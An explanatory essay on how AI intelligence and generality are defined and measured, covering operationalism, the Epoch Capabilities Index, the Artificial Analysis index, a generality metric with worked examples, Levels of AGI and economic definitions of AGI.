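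The physicist Percy Bridgman turned a similar idea into a general rule in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), arguing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". A surveyor measures a plot of land by laying down a rod, while astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. For Bridgman, these are strictly two concepts and should have two names. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang connects this view with Bridgman's laboratory work. Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges all broke down, so he had to keep devising new ones as the pressures rose. Benchmark makers have much the same problem when they have to replace a test that has become too easy for models.

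The standard objection to defining intelligence as whatever a test measures is that no test could be better than another. If temperature were defined as whatever a thermometer reads, two thermometers that disagreed would likewise both be right. Nobody could correct a benchmark's answer key either. If the key gave 12 as the answer to 3 × 5, a model that answered 15 would be wrong by definition, and changing the key would create a new concept.

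Bridgman's partial answer was to let two operations share a name if they give the same results wherever both apply, though he considered this only a practical justification. This rule would let psychologists use one name for two closely correlated test batteries, but it doesn't help them decide which battery to trust when the two disagree.

Boring offered his slogan, that intelligence is what the tests test, as a starting point. Using it that way is like trusting a thermoscope because it mostly agrees with touch. The slogan fails as a permanent definition, and Jensen, who wanted to drop the word "intelligence" altogether, had reason to call it vacuous. Boring also refused to count a maze as an intelligence test for animals until someone had shown that performance in it correlates with the common factor. A new AI benchmark would have to pass the same check.

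However, the rule needs some tests to start from. Boring's article opens with "ready-made tests of intelligence", which someone had already chosen and named. Binet, for instance, had relied partly on teachers' opinions. So the operational definition inherits the everyday concept of intelligence along with the list of tests, and a tester who starts from a different list will get a different definition.

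### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two widely used indices of AI progress show what this looks like in practice. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

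Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50 percent.

Suppose two benchmarks have an *α* of 2 and difficulties of 1 and 3. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88 percent on the easier benchmark and 12 percent on the harder one. If a tester runs one model on only the easier benchmark and it scores 88 percent, and runs another on only the harder one and it scores 50 percent, their capabilities must be 2 and 3. The tester can therefore compare the two models even though they have no benchmark in common. The tester needs other models that were run on both benchmarks to find the difficulties.

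In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. The size of the units is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A 10-point rise is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve, just as the equal units of IQ depend on an assumed bell curve. A scale stretched at the top, with the curve adjusted to match, would fit the scores equally well.

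The equation contains a single latent variable, *C*. Ho and colleagues say they assumed a single number for simplicity, and that it "of course" can't capture what models can do. Epoch AI says the index is designed to capture a broad underlying capability, and compares it to an IQ test. So the index's makers have mostly replaced the word "intelligence" but kept the idea of a hidden quantity behind the scores.

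That idea causes trouble when models have different strengths. Suppose model A has a capability of 3 in coding and 1 in vision, and model B has the reverse. A will come out ahead if most of the benchmarks they take test coding, and B will if most test vision. There are signs of this in the real data. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

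Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of the scores accounts for about half the variance. The second, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. Most of these models are versions of Claude, so the post calls the component "Claudiness". The post then describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

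The index can summarise progress in either world, but what it can predict depends on which one is real. In the deep world, a high ECI is a reason to expect success on a kind of task that nobody has tested, while in the contingent world this holds only if the developer has also worked on that kind of task. The post suggests checking whether scores on a really unusual benchmark follow the general dimension. However, outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

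Some evidence suggests that the index tracks more than the benchmarks that go into it. The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long people take to do the tasks a model can do. The index's capability estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of these times, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. METR's measure is a useful check because its unit, human working time, comes from outside the index. But newer models do better on both measures, so part of the agreement could come from general progress, as it can when two benchmarks correlate across generations of models.

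### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The testing company Artificial Analysis keeps the word "intelligence" but does not use a latent variable. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5 of the company's index, from October 2026, as a weighted average of nine evaluations.

| Category, each worth 25% | Evaluations and their weights |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office software (5%); GDP.pdf, long documents (5%) |
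| Coding | FrontierCode, changes to open-source programs (15%); Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt, physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert-level questions (10%) |

Anyone could calculate this average even if the nine sets of scores were unrelated, whereas Epoch's equation would then fit badly. The Artificial Analysis index therefore doesn't depend on a claim about what causes the scores, but the scores also can't show that combining these nine things was a mistake.

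A single average can hide large differences between categories. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. The overall score weights the four categories equally, which is reasonable, but nothing about the models requires it. Doubling the weight of knowledge work would raise the total to 29.0, and doubling the weight of science would lower it to 23.4.

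Some of the weighting comes from how scores are converted, which is less visible than the percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between competitors, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a model rated 1,500 gets 0.5 and a model rated 1,000 gets 0.25. At a weight of 15 percent, the difference between these two models is worth 3.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the difference would be worth 7.5 points, with the official weight still at 15 percent.

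The scoring rules also reflect a view of what intelligence includes. A third of the weight for AA-Omniscience depends on how rarely a model makes up answers, and a model scores zero on an office task if it breaks any of the task's restrictions. Many users will want both qualities, but some people would call them honesty or reliability and measure them separately from intelligence.

The company describes the index as a synthesis of overall language-model intelligence, without defining intelligence. In practice it uses Boring's definition, with these nine evaluations as the tests. In August, the company upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly although the models taking the tests had not changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Bridgman would have said that the concept had changed, but the company reported that rankings stayed largely the same, which is his practical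 reason for keeping the same name. The company also replaced some of the tests between August and October, so a score of 60 does not mean the same thing in both versions.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality than intelligence. They find three assumptions behind tests of intelligence and keep only one, generality, which is the aim of building systems that do many tasks well. They drop realism, the belief that a hidden capacity underlies the scores, and stability, the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent what a system can do. In their terms, the ECI depends on realism, and the Artificial Analysis index depends on stability within each version.

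They defend this with a story about three engineers who design robots for handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The stability engineer prepares for only handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and also fails, because no finite list of hidden numbers can meet the sports' conflicting demands.

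The story makes one sound point, that anyone can average a robot's scores without believing in athletic intelligence. But the realism engineer fails only because Dhar and colleagues wrote the story that way. Their own definition allows a list of three hidden numbers, one for each sport.

Their better argument is Occam's razor. If overlapping demands between tasks can explain why scores correlate, testers don't need to suppose that intelligence exists. This is a fair point about causes, and Thomson made a similar one about people over a century ago. But a few numbers inferred from a model's scores can be useful whatever causes the correlations, because testers can use them to estimate how the model would do on benchmarks it hasn't taken. An average can't be used this way unless its tasks are a fair sample of the ones people care about.

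Dhar and colleagues rely on sampling for this purpose. They argue that testing a model on *n* independent tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √*n*. If a model's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over ten randomly chosen tasks will have a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. Asking more questions per task won't reduce this error, although the paper's final bound suggests that it would. The calculation also assumes a distribution of tasks, *Q*, so if *Q* leaves out polo, even a perfectly random sample will leave it out.

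They also compare models' results on ARC-AGI with those on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, and find that a model can lead on one but not the other. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC-AGI score, but it is weaker evidence against intelligence, because users may also vote for an answer's tone or length.

### Testing the formula for generality

An average has another weakness, which Dhar and colleagues point out themselves. Two systems can have the same average although one fails only the easiest tasks and the other only the hardest. So they add a second measure, based on how success depends on difficulty. If *ψ*(*h*) is the system's average score on tasks of difficulty *h*, their formulas for a short list of tasks become

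*S*² = Σ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) and *Γ* = 1/*S*

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, *S* is the spread and *Γ* is the generality. They want a small spread to mean that a system succeeds on the easier tasks and then fails cleanly.

If five tasks have difficulties from 1 to 5, a system that solves all of them has an *h̄* of 3, so *S*² is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 and its generality is 0.32. A system that solves only the three easiest has an *h̄* of 2, so *S*² is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and its generality is 0.71. By this formula, the second system is more than twice as general as the first, even though it solves fewer tasks.

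The measure gives worse results in other cases. A system that solves only the three hardest tasks also gets 0.71, even though it fails all the easier ones. A system that solves a single task has no spread, so its generality is infinite, whichever task it is. Dividing *S*² by the number of solved tasks, as in an ordinary variance, would not help, because the two systems in the first comparison would then get 0.71 and 1.22.

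Dhar and colleagues say that their formula follows Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. The original is different. It first defines capability, *Ψ*, as the area under the curve *ψ*(*h*). It then defines *M* as the area under *h* × *ψ*(*h*), so that success on harder tasks counts for more, and the spread as

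*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

The table applies both formulas to the same tasks. In the original formula, each task covers a band of difficulty one unit wide, from 0 to 1 for the easiest and from 4 to 5 for the hardest.

| Tasks solved | Generality, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, original | Capability, original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 0.32 | infinite | 5 |
| Three easiest | 0.71 | infinite | 3 |
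| Three hardest | 0.71 | 0.29 | 3 |
| First, third and fifth | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Hardest only | infinite | 0.35 | 1 |

The original avoids the reversal because its spread is zero whenever a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, wherever that limit lies. The formula that Dhar and colleagues print instead measures distance from the middle of the solved tasks, which penalises a system for solving more of them. Their main definition, the average score, still ranks the first two systems correctly, at 1.0 and 0.6, so the mistake damages the second measure but not the proposal to evaluate breadth.

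Oddly, the original measure rates a system as perfectly general even if it can solve only the most trivial task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this because they want to allow for a general system that isn't very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things. They report capability separately, and a reader who sees only the generality figure could badly misjudge such a system.

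Unlike *g*, their measure applies to a single test-taker. They gave 496 people 23 mazes and found no dominant factor in the scores, yet some individuals were very general, meaning that they solved the easier mazes and failed the harder ones. In a test that involved continuing series of letters, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. People who call an AI system narrow have this sort of unevenness in mind, and an average score would not show it.

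The measure needs a way to rank tasks by difficulty, and the choice of ranking can change which system scores as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort irises into three species. When they counted a flower as difficult if similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When they used the number of conditions needed to classify the flower, it was a support vector machine. The most capable program also changed. For tasks as different as multiplication and storytelling, the tester would also have to decide whether to rank them by how hard people find them, by how much computation they need, or in some other way.

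### Levels of AGI

Another way to avoid a theory of intelligence is to list what a system can do and how well. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates systems on performance and generality and deliberately leaves out how they work. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. Morris and her colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging AGI.

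The scale has a clear advantage over a yes-or-no definition because people who disagree about where AGI begins could still agree that a system has moved up a level. It also separates skill from breadth, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do.

To count as Competent AGI, a system must do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. For example, it must match typical translators at translation and typical programmers at programming. Hardly any individual could do that across most tasks, so the level is more demanding than its name suggests.

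Whether a system is competent at "most tasks" also depends on how the tester divides them. Suppose a system reaches the median on four of seven tasks, and planning is one of the three it fails. If the tester splits planning into planning trips, budgets and meals, and the system fails all of them, it passes four of nine tasks and is no longer competent at most of them. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share a system must master. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but without those decisions two testers could give the same system different ratings.

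### Economically valuable work

An economic definition seems to settle which tasks matter, because work already has a value in wages and prices. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition can be used without any agreement among psychologists, and benchmark results can be checked against whether a system gets paid work done. Epoch AI uses part of the idea when it looks for economically valuable benchmarks, and so does Artificial Analysis when it gives a quarter of its index to knowledge work.

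However, the value of work changes when machines can do it. In an economy with $60 billion of office work and $40 billion of nursing, a system that outperformed people at all the office work and none of the nursing would cover 60 percent of the total, so it would qualify as AGI. If the system was cheap, the price of office work would then fall, perhaps until all of it was worth $10 billion. The same system would then cover $10 billion out of $50 billion, or 20 percent, and would no longer qualify.

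A tester could prevent this by fixing the values at a particular date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation, but then the result would depend on the date chosen. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, so a fleet of autonomous machines that could only farm might qualify as AGI if measured by the work of that year. The definition also ignores unpaid work, so it counts looking after a child only when someone is paid to do it.

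Definitions based on earnings are easier to check but less closely related to intelligence. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to tie AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits depend on prices, competitors and customers as well as on the system. Alphabet earned roughly that much in 2024, mostly from advertising. Huang's earlier standard, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, has the same problem, since one good product can make a company worth a billion dollars.

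### Using the concept without a formal theory

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of generality, but they say in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that general intelligence is a meaningful concept. Evolution never selected people for flying or deep diving, yet people designed machines in which they fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. Generality comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares think some comparisons are obvious.

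One of their examples compares Deep Blue, which could play no board game except chess, with the methods behind AlphaGo, which produced excellent players of Go, chess and Atari video games. Ranking the two doesn't require weighting the games, because AlphaGo's methods cover everything Deep Blue could do and more. The comparison is between methods of learning rather than finished programs, though, since a copy of AlphaGo that has learned only Go can't play chess.

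This kind of ranking works only when one system's range includes the other's. If one system learns law quickly and another learns chemistry quickly, ranking them again requires deciding how much weight to give each subject.

Even so, the informal concept can help someone design a test. Yudkowsky and Soares advise testers to ask how much a system learns, not how much it knows, and they illustrate this with two people new to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Suppose the town has 20 places, which makes 190 pairs, and Alice has memorised the routes between three of those pairs. A test of those three routes would favour Alice, who may well be faster on them. A test that picked a pair at random would include one of her routes less than 2 percent of the time, and Beth would do better on the rest. To design the second test, the tester needs only the idea that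 general ability should show up on routes neither person has practised, not a theory of how Beth stores the map.
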